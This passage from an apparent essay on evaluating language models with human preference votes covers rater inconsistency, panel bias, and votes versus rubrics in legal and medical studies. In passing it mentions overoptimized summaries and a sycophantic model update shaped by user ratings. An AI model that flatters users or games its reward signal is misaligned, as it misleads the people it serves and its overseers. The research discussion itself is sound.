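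Removing inconsistent raters can change the verdict too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that the less consistent half of raters in one dataset rated prompts 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half did. Excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A quality filter can therefore shift the average as well as reduce noise, though the study doesn't establish which verdicts were right.

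If raters' working conditions affect their preferences, hiring more people under the same conditions won't remove the effect. In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 20% of votes come from raters whose preferences have shifted by 15 points, which moves the overall result by 3 points regardless of the number of votes. To test whether a panel differs from real users, a team can ask a sample of users to judge the same kinds of pairs. As with rater drift, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,240 votes from each group, so it makes sense to run this comparison once per project instead of at every check.

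### Declines that raters can see

Preference votes still work well when the damage is visible. Anyone comparing the overoptimized "pls halp" summaries with earlier ones would notice the decline, and a few dozen votes would confirm it. Ghafouri and colleagues criticize preference data but think votes are probably valid when one answer is clearly better. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, even though thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed to the sycophantic update.

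Votes can also detect differences in quality better than a detailed scoring guide. Yang and colleagues had a language model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality. In direct comparisons, lawyers preferred the document intended to be better 66.9% of the time. When they scored documents against expert-written criteria, that document scored higher only 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. Scoring a document also took more than twice as long as making a comparison. The reversal test showed that some of the advantage of direct comparisons came from length, but a team that replaced votes with a checklist could easily end up with a less sensitive test.

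Even the medical study is more favourable to votes than its title suggests. Clinicians rated the answer they chose as no safer than the other in 46% of the votes with complete ratings, but this includes the 42% of votes where they rated both answers equally safe. When the safety ratings differed, clinicians chose the answer they rated safer 93% of the time (own calculation). However, the same clinician gave both the ratings and the vote, so a general impression may have influenced both, and neither would reveal a danger that the clinician missed.

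Elhassan and colleagues propose reversing a vote when the clinician rated the rejected answer as safer or more accurate. Reversing these votes changed the ranking of the models, but they didn't test the new ranking against an independent measure of harm. To help decide whether to stop training, a team could ask experts to flag unsafe answers while they vote and count the flags separately from the win rate. Flagging would add little work.
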